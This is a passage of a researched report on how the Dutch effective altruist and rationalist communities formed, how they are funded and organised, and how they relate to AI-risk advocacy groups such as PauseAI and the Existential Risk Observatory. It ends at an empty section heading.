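# Effective altruist and rationalist networks behind AI-risk advocacy in the Netherlands

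## What are effective altruism and the rationalist community, and who belongs to them in the Netherlands?

Two organisations that campaign on the danger of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began in the Netherlands. The Existential Risk Observatory, a foundation in Amsterdam, has tried since 2021 to bring the subject into newspapers and public debate. PauseAI, which started in Utrecht in 2023, organises protests and demands an international pause on training the most powerful AI systems. People in two international movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community, had already worried about this danger for years, and both movements have Dutch groups. We need to define some terms before judging how far the campaigns grew out of those groups rather than alongside them.

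### The movements and their argument about AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good, and try to give or work accordingly. One member might give a tenth of their salary to malaria charities, while another might retrain as an AI researcher. EA Netherlands (EAN), the national organisation that supports the Dutch groups, runs a shared office in Amsterdam whose regular users work on AI safety, global health, climate, animal welfare and government policy. Many effective altruists give priority to AI, but not all of them worry about it.

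The rationalist community has a different goal, which is to reason better by noticing one's own biases, putting numbers on beliefs and changing them when new evidence comes in. Its members gather around the online forum LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong, wrote about the danger of machines smarter than people long before most academics did, and his readers took up the subject. In the Netherlands, the community exists mostly through meetups. Rationality - NL aims to hold one event a month and lists nine between July 2022 and February 2024, including a winter solstice gathering in Amsterdam and a New Year's meetup in Zwolle. The true number is higher, since the organisers announce some events only on their chat server.

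Both movements use the term existential risk to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In describing its mission, the Existential Risk Observatory puts the risk of human extinction in the next hundred years at one in six and credits the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including a collapse that some people survive, so the estimate for extinction alone would be lower. The figure is also his considered judgement, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate.

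The effective altruist case for prioritising AI risk rests on comparing causes by how much good each extra euro or hour would do. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large US grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, compares causes on importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money already goes to it) and tractability (how much more money would help). Extinction is about as important as a problem can be, because it would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations. Cutting its probability by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 of the eight billion people now living, not counting future generations. The case also depends on the claim that developers may soon build AI systems more capable than people and have no reliable way to control them. Coefficient Giving argues that AI companies spend too little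 on safety because they profit immediately from stronger systems while much of the risk falls on others. If this is right, a modest sum spent early on AI risk could do more good than it would almost anywhere else.

People reject this argument for different reasons. Some give little weight to future generations, though the argument can still hold if the risk is large and near. Others accept the stakes but doubt that anyone can tell which projects make a catastrophe less likely and which make it more likely. Coefficient Giving partly agrees. For goals such as preventing a catastrophe, it relies more on qualitative comparison than on formal calculation, because the result is so hard to measure. Still, the argument persuades some people. According to the profile *Otto Barten*, on the AI policy site of the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory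 was a sustainable energy engineer who started it when he realised that existential risks were "even more important than climate".

### Research, field-building and advocacy

People who accept the argument respond to it in quite different ways, but outsiders tend to lump them together. *Help us mitigate AI risks*, the donation page of the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, lists research, field-building and advocacy as separate things donors can fund. The same distinction is useful in the Netherlands.

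Technical researchers try to make AI systems safer or to understand how they work. For instance, a few master's students at the University of Amsterdam study mechanistic interpretability in a student group, according to AI Safety Amsterdam's *About us*. Researchers in this field try to work out which internal calculations lead a model to its output.

Field-building means bringing more people into AI safety work through courses, events, mentoring and offices. Its standard tool is AI Safety Fundamentals, a reading and discussion course that local groups run from a shared curriculum. For its 2026 courses, AI Safety Amsterdam used the curriculum from BlueDot, an organisation that develops such courses, and supplied its own discussion leaders. The forum post *AI safety university groups* argues for field-building at universities because a reading group can attract dozens of participants, many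 of whom a general EA group would never have reached. If that is right, some members of a Dutch AI safety group will have no other tie to effective altruism.

Advocacy is public campaigning, press work and lobbying to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Advocates address voters, journalists and politicians, whereas field-builders look for future colleagues. Leading a reading group in Delft does not make someone a campaigner, and they may well think campaigning is a bad idea.

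The division between groups that do public outreach and those that teach or do research is not always clear. AI Safety Initiative Groningen, a student group that otherwise runs courses and hackathons, announced a weekly newsletter for a large general audience in *Practicing Public Outreach*, with subjects ranging from bias to extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, an outreach group, planned from the start to also research which ways of communicating existential risk work best.

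### Who is there

EAN estimates that the Dutch EA community has about 750 actively involved people in about 16 local groups, with a national staff of two. It counts about 86 people who work in jobs it considers high-impact or give substantial sums. Dutch people made up 5.8 per cent of respondents to the movement's international survey, which would make the Dutch community the fourth-largest nationally, and Amsterdam ranks as the largest hub outside Britain and the United States. The survey is voluntary, so the ranking partly reflects which countries' members choose to respond. According to EAN, Dutch members are mostly working professionals with a median age of 32, and are older and more evenly split between men and women than the movement as a whole.

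The Dutch EA community is large for a country of 18 million, but tiny as an association. Effective Altruism Netherlands (EAN) compares it with the Dutch mountaineering society, which has 80,000 members. The community is easy to join, and EAN advertises monthly drinks at the Amsterdam office where newcomers are especially welcome. The category "actively involved" is EAN's own.

At least five university cities have AI safety groups. The Amsterdam group dates from September 2023, according to Stoop (2024), who interviewed a co-founder, the doctoral student Leonard Bereska, for the University of Amsterdam magazine *Folia*. In Delft, the computer science student Jan Wehner and others wanted to help students and academics reduce the risks of AI systems, according to Delta's *Humans of TU Delft*. The AI Safety Initiative Groningen says it was founded in 2022. The Eindhoven AI Safety Team and the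 Tilburg AI Safety Initiative describe their purpose in almost identical words, including the hope that AI will not be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, so at least one presumably copied the text. Utrecht, where PauseAI began, has a general student group, Effective Altruism Utrecht.

PauseAI began largely outside universities. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold in May 2023 because he could no longer ignore the risks of AI, and the group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

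| Group | City | Founded | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Netherlands | Amsterdam | Before 2021 | Supports local EA groups; introductory course, shared office, conferences |
| Rationality - NL | Nationwide | By 2022 | Meetups and workshops on reasoning |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Amsterdam | 2021 | Press work and events on existential risk |
| AI Safety Initiative Groningen | Groningen | 2022 | Courses, talks, hackathons, newsletter |
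| AI Safety Amsterdam | Amsterdam | 2023 | Courses, talks, student research |
| Delft AI Safety Initiative | Delft | – | Courses, hackathons, events |
| Eindhoven AI Safety Team | Eindhoven | – | Learning and discussion about AI risk |
| Tilburg AI Safety Initiative | Tilburg | – | The same, mainly on law and policy |
| PauseAI | Utrecht | 2023 | Protests, volunteer organising, lobbying |

The groups share some people. Effective Altruism Eindhoven treats its regular meetups as rationality meetups too, and has had an AI safety subgroup. Pierre Vandenberghe, one of the organisers of Rationality - NL, was a content marketer on the Observatory's team in 2021. Barten, the Observatory's founder, also sits on the board of PauseAI. However, when the Observatory introduced itself on the EA Forum in 2021, it wrote of "significant overlap with Effective Altruism" and offered to cooperate, which suggests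 that EA Netherlands had not set it up.

### Where the money comes from

A few funders recur in the accounts of these groups.

- Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, whom GiveWell (2017) identifies as a co-founder of Facebook and Asana.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes mainly the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; for the round in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators advised Tallinn on grants.
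- The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the international body behind most of EAN's budget, depends on donors in its turn.
- The Long-Term Future Fund pools gifts from several donors and makes grants to reduce existential risk.

These four funders are not all independent of one another. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *July 2021* that the Long-Term Future Fund received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF in 2021. A Dutch group with grants from both funds could therefore list two backers even though much of its money came from Tallinn.

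### The Dutch foundation and its tax status

Both campaigns have the legal form of a *stichting*, the Dutch foundation. *The Netherlands Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe 2024* (van Veen, 2024) describes a stichting as a legal person without members that pursues a purpose set out in its articles. It needs no minimum capital, although the English word "foundation" suggests a large endowment. One person can set one up with a notary, whose fee is €500 to €1,000 according to *The stichting* by the Chamber of Commerce (KVK).

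A foundation (*stichting*) has no members and its board makes the decisions, whereas the members of an association (*vereniging*) may vote on important ones. PauseAI's volunteers around the world therefore have no legal right to vote in the Dutch foundation, though a foundation can grant such rights in its articles. The board of PauseAI's foundation consists of Meindertsma as chairman, Michiel van den Ingh as treasurer and Barten as secretary. Dutch law allows foundations to lobby and advocate, provided that this fits their stated purpose.

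A foundation can then apply to the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, for the status of *Algemeen Nut Beogende Instelling* (ANBI), or public benefit organisation. It must devote at least 90 per cent of its efforts to the public benefit. It must also keep a current policy plan, hold no more assets than its work requires and pay its directors no more than expenses and a small attendance fee (Belastingdienst, *What conditions must be met by an ANBI?*). An ANBI pays no tax on gifts and inheritances, and its donors can deduct what they give (Belastingdienst, *Which tax advantages are available to a Public Benefit Organisation?*). Van Veen includes advocacy among the purposes that qualify. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, Stichting PauseAI was founded on 13 February 2024, nine months after the campaign began, and has been an ANBI since that day. The Center for Future Generations (2024),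 a think tank with a broader brief, is also a Dutch foundation and includes managing risks from AI among its aims.

An ANBI has to publish the names of its board members, its policy plan, an activity report and a financial report within six months of the end of its financial year. Van Veen notes, however, that an ANBI need not send its accounts to the tax authority every year, and that foundations need not report their donors to public authorities. PauseAI chose a first financial year that ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025, so its first annual report was not due until mid-2026.

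### Who does the counting

Most figures about these groups therefore come from the groups themselves. The estimate of 750 active members comes from a summary of EAN's application to CEA for another grant, and applicants have reasons to look large and useful. EAN also admits failures in the summary, judging that only one of six events meant to reach new circles in 2025 really did. It also paid an outside firm, Bath Social & Development Research, to interview 24 people without telling the interviewers whose work they were evaluating. Such checks are rare, and this one did not test the membership estimate.

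The Existential Risk Observatory set itself the goal of raising the number of Dutch articles on existential risk by at least 25 per cent. For its first result, it counted seven articles in the national print media that had appeared in 2021 without its help and two that it had added, and reported a rise of 29 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the increase consists of only two articles and depends on the Observatory's own view of which ones it had caused.

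Shared membership is harder to establish than press coverage because the groups seldom record it. Team pages and board lists include people with a title, such as Barten and Vandenberghe. They leave out volunteers, both those who heard about a protest over drinks at the EA office and those who had never heard of effective altruism before turning up.

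## How did the Dutch networks form before 2022?

The Dutch groups began with readers of LessWrong who wanted to meet. On 12 November 2013, a user called steven0461 proposed meeting on a Saturday afternoon at the Starbucks beside Amsterdam Central Station. A commenter on *Meetup : Amsterdam* (2013) asked whether this would be the city's first LessWrong meetup. Seven people came on 23 November, and one of them commented there that this was "not bad for so small a country".

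They met again three weeks later in Utrecht. In the invitation, *Meetup : Utrecht* (2013), the organiser recalled that the Amsterdam conversation had ranged from general rationality to Bitcoin and "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for a superhuman AI whose goals are good for people. A reader from Diemen, just outside Amsterdam, replied that they and another LessWrong member in Diemen were effective altruists. Effective altruism and the danger of AI were both part of the Dutch scene within its first month.

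For a while the effective altruist and rationalist movements were practically one group. *Meetup : Utrecht: More on effective altruism* (2014) invited topics from either movement and asked what people wanted the group to become. By that December the group had a joint page on the events site Meetup, with the abbreviation LWEANL in its address, and *Meetup : Utrecht: Rationality Games* (2014) referred readers to it for details. The January 2015 programme included a session on what effective altruism means and another titled *Meetup : Utrecht: a critique of effective altruism*. According to Effective Altruism in the Netherlands' *What is effective altruism?*, members began each meeting by taking turns to share personal news and their plans until the next one, partly to encourage each other.

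The effective altruists kept the page, which Effective Altruism Netherlands now manages for local EA organisers. By 2025 it had 246 past events. The rationalists met less regularly. In November 2016 the weekly overview *New LW Meetup* (2016) listed Amsterdam among cities whose meetups were new or followed a break of more than a year. The organisers picked four LessWrong essays on changing one's mind for *Meetup #6* (2016), planned for the following week. They chose the early date because many of them would be at an EA conference in Oxford soon after. In April 2017 readers of Slate Star Codex, the blog Scott Alexander wrote before Astral Codex Ten, also met in Amsterdam. *SSC Meetups Everywhere* did not mark Amsterdam as one of the cities where an existing LessWrong group had offered to host.

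### EA Netherlands in 2017

Remmelt Ellen and Sjir Hoeijmakers tried to turn the meetups into a national organisation. Ellen was still finishing a degree, and Hoeijmakers had worked on basic income experiments. According to their review of the first year, they registered EA Netherlands as a charity in early January 2017, with support from two people at Effective Giving, an organisation for large donors. Neither founder drew a salary.

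The founders began by supporting volunteer projects, including a crowd-acting campaign, in which people commit to doing something together, and a page in a booklet for new students. Both ran into trouble because the founders could not find volunteers who knew effective altruism well and also had marketing skills, so they ended up micromanaging. Most local organisers were students. Several were happy to hold a monthly pub evening, but most lacked the time or motivation to develop their groups further.

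The official launch on 28 May went much better. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose arguments about helping distant strangers inspired many effective altruists, introduced the event, and 139 people registered. Some had applied online, and the founders had invited others because of their position in a particular sector. Participants gave an average score of 6.5 out of 8 when asked whether the day had made them more or less enthusiastic about effective altruism. A brainstorm about new projects led to few concrete results, but in a separate session on AI safety, one participant described an idea for an online course and found capable volunteers to start on it.

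Based on this small success, Ellen and Hoeijmakers decided that EA Netherlands should build specialised networks, each with an organiser, clear goals and its own metrics. They expected to be working with five by October. They explored networks for policy, professional services, corporate entrepreneurs and animal advocacy. They also approached the LessWrong community in Amsterdam as a possible partner, which suggests that the effective altruists and rationalists had become more separate since sharing a Meetup page.

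Some of these initiatives grew, but the talks led to no significant new collaboration. The founders found few capable organisers with time to spare and struggled to explain to existing organisers what they would gain. They also said that they had both taken leave during these months and had spent too long reaching consensus. Their main lesson was that the Dutch community still had too few skilled and committed people for the networks they had in mind.

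### Why the Centre for Effective Altruism said no

At the end of June 2017, EA Netherlands applied to EA Grants, a funding programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Two months later, CEA referred the founders to Coefficient Giving, then called the Open Philanthropy Project. Open Philanthropy's staff passed the decision on the application back to CEA, which rejected it.

According to Ellen and Hoeijmakers, CEA had two doubts, one of which was about coordination. Each new national organisation is another group that can make mistakes in promoting effective altruism, for instance by spreading a diluted version of its ideas. CEA linked this to the "unilateralist's curse". If ten groups can each decide alone to carry out a risky publicity stunt, it will happen if just one group wrongly judges it a good idea, even if the other nine would have held back. The Dutch strategy was vague and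 relied on trusting other people to build networks, so CEA found it hard to tell how large this risk was.

CEA staff were also unsure whether the founders, Ellen and Hoeijmakers, were at least as capable as someone CEA would hire for the job. We only have the founders' account of this, but people rarely invent such an unflattering reason for their own rejection.

CEA had a fair case for refusing, since the founders had already changed strategy once and were about to do so again. The founders' reply, that a movement is fragile if its agenda depends on a few small circles, was also reasonable. The refusal left the organisation with very little money. For 2018 the founders budgeted €575 a month for overheads, including €300 for volunteer reimbursements, and after one donation of €1,000 they were seeking another €5,900 for the year. A more ambitious plan with paid staff would have needed up to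 €43,480 more. Ellen was living on student loans and considered social security as a last resort.

Without a grant, they turned to lectures and events. Hoeijmakers would give talks, write magazine articles and represent effective altruism in the Dutch media, while Ellen would organise monthly problem-solving afternoons, retreats and an annual conference. They planned to judge themselves mainly by how many of the people they referred to 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, were accepted for individual coaching. An organisation judged this way benefits from finding a few promising people and has little reason to seek the attention of a large public, even with one of its founders assigned to the press. EA Netherlands eventually got CEA's money and grew considerably after 2022.

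### RAISE, a course for future AI safety researchers

The course idea from the launch became RAISE (Road to AI Safety Excellence). Toon Alfrink, a bachelor's student with 10 to 15 spare hours a week, founded it.

Ellen and Hoeijmakers trace the project to the launch. *Raising funds to establish a new AI Safety charity*, which the RAISE team wrote nine months into the work, credits the idea to a brainstorm by "LessWrong Netherlands" on how to make a real difference in AI safety. These accounts are compatible, because Ellen and Hoeijmakers say the idea was "recent" when it came up in their session. Most likely, the rationalists had the idea and the EA event supplied the first volunteers.

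The project went public on 15 June 2017, under an earlier name. *Announcing AASAA* (2017) argued that AI safety had only about 50 researchers and lacked talent more than money. It said that many clever people wanted to join the field but had to learn the subject alone from difficult papers, with no guarantee of a job. It argued that a good online course would make this easier and would later help persuade universities to teach the subject. When a commenter asked for evidence that talent was the main shortage, the reply was a quotation from November 2015, which is thin support for a two-year project.

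By January 2018 five people shared full responsibility for the project, among them Alfrink, Ellen and Veerle de Goederen, according to LessWrong's *Road To AI Safety Excellence*. Thirteen people attended a weekly study group, where they summarised research papers and turned the summaries into mind maps and then lecture scripts. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos on AI safety, filmed the lectures, and others then wrote exercises for each video. The first topic was corrigibility, the study of how to build AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off.

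The work was slow. After nine months the volunteers had written 12 scripts and finished one pilot lesson, which had taken about three months. In the fundraising post the team estimated that covering all of AI safety at this pace would take more than five years, and asked for $30,000 to hire a content developer. More than 80 people had signed up to volunteer, but Alfrink writes in *RAISE post-mortem* (2019) that most did not show up consistently. The project moved towards paying people and could afford roughly one full-time worker on a low wage. It never had more than two months of funding in hand, and Alfrink spent nearly all his time on overhead instead of the course.

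Then the team moved to the EA Hotel, a guesthouse in the English seaside town of Blackpool that gave people cheap or free lodging while they worked on EA projects. With lower living costs, RAISE grew to about four full-time workers and produced lessons much faster. In February 2019, *RAISE is launching their MVP* announced two series of lessons. One taught inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from their behaviour. The other covered iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training stronger AI systems in steps, in which a person helped by copies of the current system trains the next one. RAISE published the eighth and last lesson of the first series on 22 April 2019.

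RAISE ended two months later, after an AI safety research organisation, which asked Alfrink not to name it, stopped its experimental funding and the Long-Term Future Fund rejected a grant request. Alfrink asked what version of RAISE they would fund, and they answered roughly that they shared the vision but did not think the product was good enough to continue. Another insider told him that the field needed better research more than it needed more researchers. Alfrink was out of money and tired, and went to work as a software developer at a Dutch government bank.

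Other people in the field gave similar reasons in the forum discussion *Why were people skeptical about RAISE*. One wrote that the team had no visible experience of alignment research and so taught obvious things rather than useful ones. Another doubted that a course could teach people to ask questions nobody had thought of, which this commenter saw as the most valuable kind of contribution. The person who opened the discussion believed that RAISE had closed because its own study found no significant improvement. Alfrink, who was there, doesn't mention such a study.

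Alfrink agreed with much of the criticism, calling the project "downright quixotic" for a student who knew perhaps 20 rationalists in the Netherlands and no funders. Around the time he started it, he had visited Berkeley, heard a new prediction that superhuman AI was only 15 years away, and felt he had to do something at once.

In November 2021 Alfrink added a better explanation of RAISE's failure to *RAISE post-mortem*. AGI Safety Fundamentals, a new course in Cambridge, England, looked likely to succeed, and he was surprised that the difference was not due to more money or more senior staff. Its organisers had used existing readings, whereas RAISE had tried to write everything from scratch. The Dutch had seen the demand for such a course early, but Dutch student groups now run AI Safety Fundamentals, which grew out of the Cambridge course, in their own cities.

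### The rationalists start again

By 2022 the rationalist scene had faded. In *July Meet Up*, Shoshannah Tekofsky (2022) invited rationalists from all over the country to a park in Utrecht on 16 July, calling it the first meetup in "an attempt to revive the scene in NL". Tekofsky had set up a server on the chat platform Discord, which gained more than 30 members in two weeks. Tekofsky also shared a spreadsheet for voting on activities and offered to run a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Only two people marked themselves as going on LessWrong, but that is probably a poor guide to attendance, since the organising happened on Discord.

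Readers of Astral Codex Ten brought in more people. Vandenberghe (2022) announced an Amsterdam meetup for 10 September 2022 in *ACX Meetup*, and 23 people signed up, over three times as many as had come to the Starbucks in 2013. Another meetup that year was held at a family home in Hattem, a small town near Zwolle. *Hattem Netherlands ACX Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022) said that children were welcome, since the hosts' own would be there. Under the name Rationality - NL, the organisers later held a workshop on applied rationality in October 2023 and a discussion evening in Zwolle in February 2024, the last event on the public list.

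The Astral Codex Ten meetups continue. The organiser of the autumn 2025 meetup in Amsterdam's Westerpark suggested bringing dogs and a frisbee (*Amsterdam*, 2025). *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) listed Dutch meetups in Amsterdam on 3 May and Eindhoven on 9 May.

The Netherlands had only two meetups on the list, while Switzerland, with half the population, had four, and Germany, with less than five times the population, had 14. Denmark, with six million inhabitants, also had two, and the one in Copenhagen was about existential risk from AI. The list is a rough measure, because a city appears only if someone there volunteers to organise a meetup. But it does not support the idea that an unusually large rationalist scene explains why campaigning on AI took off in the Netherlands. Dutch effective altruists are a better candidate, because they made up a high share of respondents to their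 movement's survey.

### What the campaigners could have inherited

When the Existential Risk Observatory started in 2021, Dutch effective altruists had a national organisation and eight years of experience bringing strangers together. Some had also tried to work on AI risk together. They had no money to pass on, as the budgets of EA Netherlands and RAISE show.

They also had no campaign. RAISE had wanted to reach students in general, but it narrowed its audience to people who already accepted the philosophical case for worrying about AI. Ellen and Hoeijmakers report that they helped RAISE focus on those most committed to becoming researchers and most capable of it. The press work they describe was about effective altruism and Singer's book. Their plans for 2018 included no protests or lobbying on AI, and CEA's worry about careless promotion would have discouraged such activities.

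These networks had only a few personal links to AI-risk advocacy. Ellen, who helped run RAISE, later became an activist against AI development. Pierre Vandenberghe worked for the Observatory the year before he organised the Amsterdam meetup. Otto Barten and Joep Meindertsma, who founded the two campaigns, are not among the 20 people Alfrink thanked for keeping RAISE going, and neither helped to organise the early meetups under his own name. Either may have attended a meetup in Utrecht, since most attendees left no name.

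## What did EA Netherlands build after 2022, and what did it do for AI safety?

EA Netherlands (EAN) took on two full-time community builders in February 2022, five years after its two unpaid founders registered it as a charity. Over the next year and a half, it opened a shared office, set up a payroll and helped students start a dozen local groups. Nearly all of this was open to people working on any cause. EAN contributed to AI safety partly through a few events on the subject and partly through members of the general groups who decided to work on it.

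### A course, 40 volunteers and eight desks

In *EA Netherland's Theory of Change*, EA Netherlands described its main problem as a shortage of "highly-engaged effective altruists". By this it meant people who care about others impartially, think hard about how to help and act on their conclusions, for instance by changing jobs or giving away much of their income. They don't have to call themselves effective altruists.

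EAN tries to produce more of them in three ways. It offers newcomers a free introductory course, mostly online. It gives the volunteers who run local groups, about 40 of them in 2025, individual mentoring, quarterly meetings and an annual retreat, and relies on them to look after ordinary members. For people who already work on the movement's causes, it provides an office, retreats and a conference roughly every 18 months. These are EAGx conferences, which local people organise with money from CEA.

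EAN also tried to help professionals change careers. It gave about 50 individual advice sessions and ran a pilot programme with 30 participants, but judged itself not particularly good at this work. Around the same time, the School for Moral Ambition, co-founded by the writer Rutger Bregman, began recruiting the same kind of people. EAN therefore shifted to field-building for researchers and practitioners, and gave AI safety as an example of such a field.

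The office in Amsterdam has eight desks. In March 2026, James Herbert and a co-director who posts as mariekedev reviewed EAN's year in the summary of its grant application. Herbert and mariekedev (2026), in *EA Netherlands*, report that users filled 53 to 78 per cent of the desks, or four to six on a typical day, and that 36 to 39 different people came each month. In a survey of 24 users, the average respondent claimed to gain three productive hours a day by working there. That figure may be too high, because people who dislike an office tend to stop coming before anyone surveys them. Seventeen of the 24 had received money from effective altruist funders, so the office mostly serves people who already have a place in the movement.

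### Growth in 2022 and since

Growth was by far the fastest in the first year after the hires. By EAN's count, the number of university groups rose from 1 to 13 between 2021 and 2022, and the number of city groups from 1 to 3. Introductory course completions rose from 45 to about 400. About 350 of these came through EAN and the local groups it had helped, and the rest through an online programme run by CEA.

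| Measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course completions, all Dutch participants | 45 | about 400 | about 200 | about 250 |
| Completions of EAN's in-house course only | – | – | 36 | 87 |
| Local groups | 2 | 16 | – | about 16 |
| EAGx attendance | – | over 650 | 380 | 517 |

Herbert and mariekedev's headline figure for 2025 is 87 completions of EAN's own course, a rise of 140 per cent. This is not comparable with the 400 of 2022, which included people who took any introductory programme, including those of the student groups. The comparable number for 2025 is about 250, which the co-directors say "seems" to be up from about 200 the year before.

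Even on the comparable count, fewer people finished a course in 2025 than in 2022. The fall was in the courses run by local groups and in CEA's online programme. The in-house course had about 60 graduates in the first year or so after the hires, so the other courses must have had around 300 or more completions in 2022 and only about 160 in 2025. The number of local groups has hardly changed.

Conference attendance followed a similar pattern. Over 650 people attended the 2022 conference in Rotterdam, which the city's student group had initiated and mostly staffed. The 2024 conference in Utrecht drew 380 people, and the December 2025 conference in Amsterdam drew 517 from 906 applicants. The co-directors correctly report this as 36 per cent growth, but attendance was still a fifth below 2022, though the December date clashed with exams and holidays.

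One obvious possible cause of the dip is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, though these figures can't confirm it. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and a US court later convicted him of fraud.

Much of EAN's recent growth came from advertising. In early 2024 almost no applicants for the in-house course came through Instagram; by mid-2025 well over half did. The share of applicants who had heard of effective altruism but never engaged with it rose from 41 to 64 per cent. But a larger share of applicants dropped out. In 2024, 36 of about 93 applicants finished the course, while in 2025, 87 finished out of at least three times as many. Participants also became less likely to recommend the course to others.

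The Dutch community is still large by the movement's standards. It accounts for 5.8 per cent of respondents to the EA Survey, the fourth-largest share of any country. That share depends on who chooses to fill in the survey, but pledges to give money away offer a separate check. People in the Netherlands took 85 pledges with the charity Giving What We Can in 2025, down from 113 in 2024, and 52 of the 85 were trial pledges. The 2025 total amounts to 4.8 per million inhabitants, which EA Netherlands compares with 3.9 in Britain, 1.7 in the United States and 1.6 in Germany. Despite the fall, the pledges support the survey's picture of an unusually strong community, although they don't show whether the people who made them worry about AI.

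EAN commissioned Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, to survey a representative sample of the Dutch population. Early results suggest that only 0.5 to 1.5 per cent really know what effective altruism is, so a campaigner could not have relied on the movement's name to reach the Dutch public about AI.

### Rutger Bregman's endorsement

For a while the movement did have a famous Dutch advocate in Bregman, a historian whose book *Humankind* was an international bestseller. He wrote several articles about effective altruism and discussed it on podcasts. EAN regarded his support as one of the main lessons of 2022, and used the effect of a single link from him on its LinkedIn page as an example.

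EAN doesn't claim to have won Bregman over, and says he mostly followed his own curiosity. Before he had said much about the movement in public, a student organiser sent him a cheeky message proposing an event. When Bregman agreed, the organiser booked a lecture hall for 500 people and got other university groups to help fill it. About 375 people came to hear Bregman debate effective altruism with an economist and a philosopher. Newspapers and magazines ran long features around this time, along with a few critical articles that EAN's board replied to.

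Bregman then grew more critical. In his next book, *Moral Ambition*, he used the movement to show both how much people can achieve by setting priorities ruthlessly and how badly this can go wrong, citing Bankman-Fried as a warning. Some effective altruists regretted losing him as an ally, though one of them thought his own project looked very much like effective altruism repackaged for a wider public.

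The School for Moral Ambition pays professionals to leave their careers and work on neglected problems. It chooses problems that are "sizable, solvable, and sorely overlooked", which are nearly the same three tests (importance, tractability and neglectedness) that lead many effective altruists to AI. The School chose other problems, and the professional fellowships listed in its *Follow our fellows* by November 2026 deal with tax, tobacco and food. One current fellow works at an AI start-up, but the job is to help the food fellows and their host organisations use the start-up's software.

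The School has begun to include AI safety in its programme for American students. One of the 12 Harvard students in its first group spent the summer at an organisation called AI Plan, which The School for Moral Ambition's *U.S. University Fellowships* also lists as a host. When the School expanded the programme to four more universities, Bregman (2026), in *If you've lost faith in this generation, watch this five-minute video*, listed lead poisoning, child poverty, factory farming and then AI safety among the causes students could work on. So far this is a small part of the School's work, and it began long after the Dutch campaigns did.

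Bregman himself went much further in early 2026, when he backed a boycott of ChatGPT. VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026) connects the boycott to OpenAI's cooperation with the American government. Bregman's reasons then were political. In *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, he attacked a $25 million political bet by OpenAI's president and asked readers to cancel their subscriptions.

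By November, Bregman was writing about extinction. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) admits that he had agreed with the sceptics for years. When he met young researchers who had devoted their careers to the danger of rogue AI, he had thought, "what a waste of talent". He changed his mind after comparing predictions and finding that the sceptics had repeatedly been wrong, while people who expected rapid progress had mostly been right. According to Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, Bregman ended a video version by asking viewers to protest, call their representatives and donate to AI safety groups. Foster thought this advice was absurdly tame for people facing armageddon.

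Bregman sided with the campaigners more than three years after Joep Meindertsma's first protest in Brussels. He knew effective altruists well during those years but didn't share their concern about AI, and he says he changed his mind because of the forecasters' record. His earlier endorsement brought the Dutch movement members and publicity, but it can't have done much to spread the case for worrying about AI.

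### Retreats, new groups and co-working days

EAN's work on AI safety began with retreats. It organised four in the first year and a half after the hires, for groups including university organisers, professionals and people interested in AI safety.

EAN's support for students probably mattered more. It helped start general effective altruism groups at universities, and members of several of them then set up AI groups. The Delft AI Safety Initiative and the Eindhoven AI Safety Team both started this way. The Utrecht students' AI safety group had 22 participants, many of them taking a master's in AI, and one person who completed its course later launched the European network ENAIS. In The Hague, the general group ran courses on AI governance. EAN contributed indirectly in these cases, by training and encouraging the groups' organisers, and the members then chose to focus on AI. Some of these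 students might have started an AI group without EAN, particularly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but they would first have had to find each other.

New organisations have also come out of the wider community. Herbert and mariekedev trace Aithos, which does AI safety research, to EAN's 2024 retreat, and they mention a new Dutch Network for AI Safety. EAN has published a guide to AI safety careers, which mariekedev lists. People in the field also attend general events. For example, EAN advertised a vegan dinner in Nijmegen, hosted by someone who had recently moved back after working on AI governance in The Hague and Brussels. The topic was how to be useful when the big decisions are made in other cities.

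In 2025 EAN held three AI safety co-working days, where people in the field got to know each other. Total attendance was 44, which may count some people more than once.

EAN had meant these days to bring in outsiders, and counted them among its "wide bridge" events, a term from the sociologist Damon Centola. News can reach a new circle through a single acquaintance, but Centola argues that people take up a demanding belief or habit only when several people they know reinforce it. Concern about AI risk, for example, is more likely to catch on in a lawyers' association if five members have friends in AI safety than if a lone AI researcher joins. EAN therefore wanted events at which two communities would form many ties at once, and aimed for at least a quarter of attendees to be new to effective altruism.

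Only 9 per cent of people at the co-working days were new, or about four people. An event on women's empowerment, organised with partners in global health and economic development, attracted 26 people, more than half of them new. EAN concluded that outreach works better when a partner brings its own network. It still valued the co-working days because they helped people already in Dutch AI safety to coordinate. That is useful in a country with few junior jobs in the field, where beginners can easily feel alone.

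EAN's other programmes suggest that AI does not dominate its work. In 2025 it ran six rationality workshops for 76 people, taking on some of the work that Dutch rationalists once did themselves. For 2026 it planned a more "cause-neutral" introductory course and more regular in-person events. It also needed a successor to mariekedev, and Herbert now directs EAN with Ricardo van Mildert.

### What 24 interviews found

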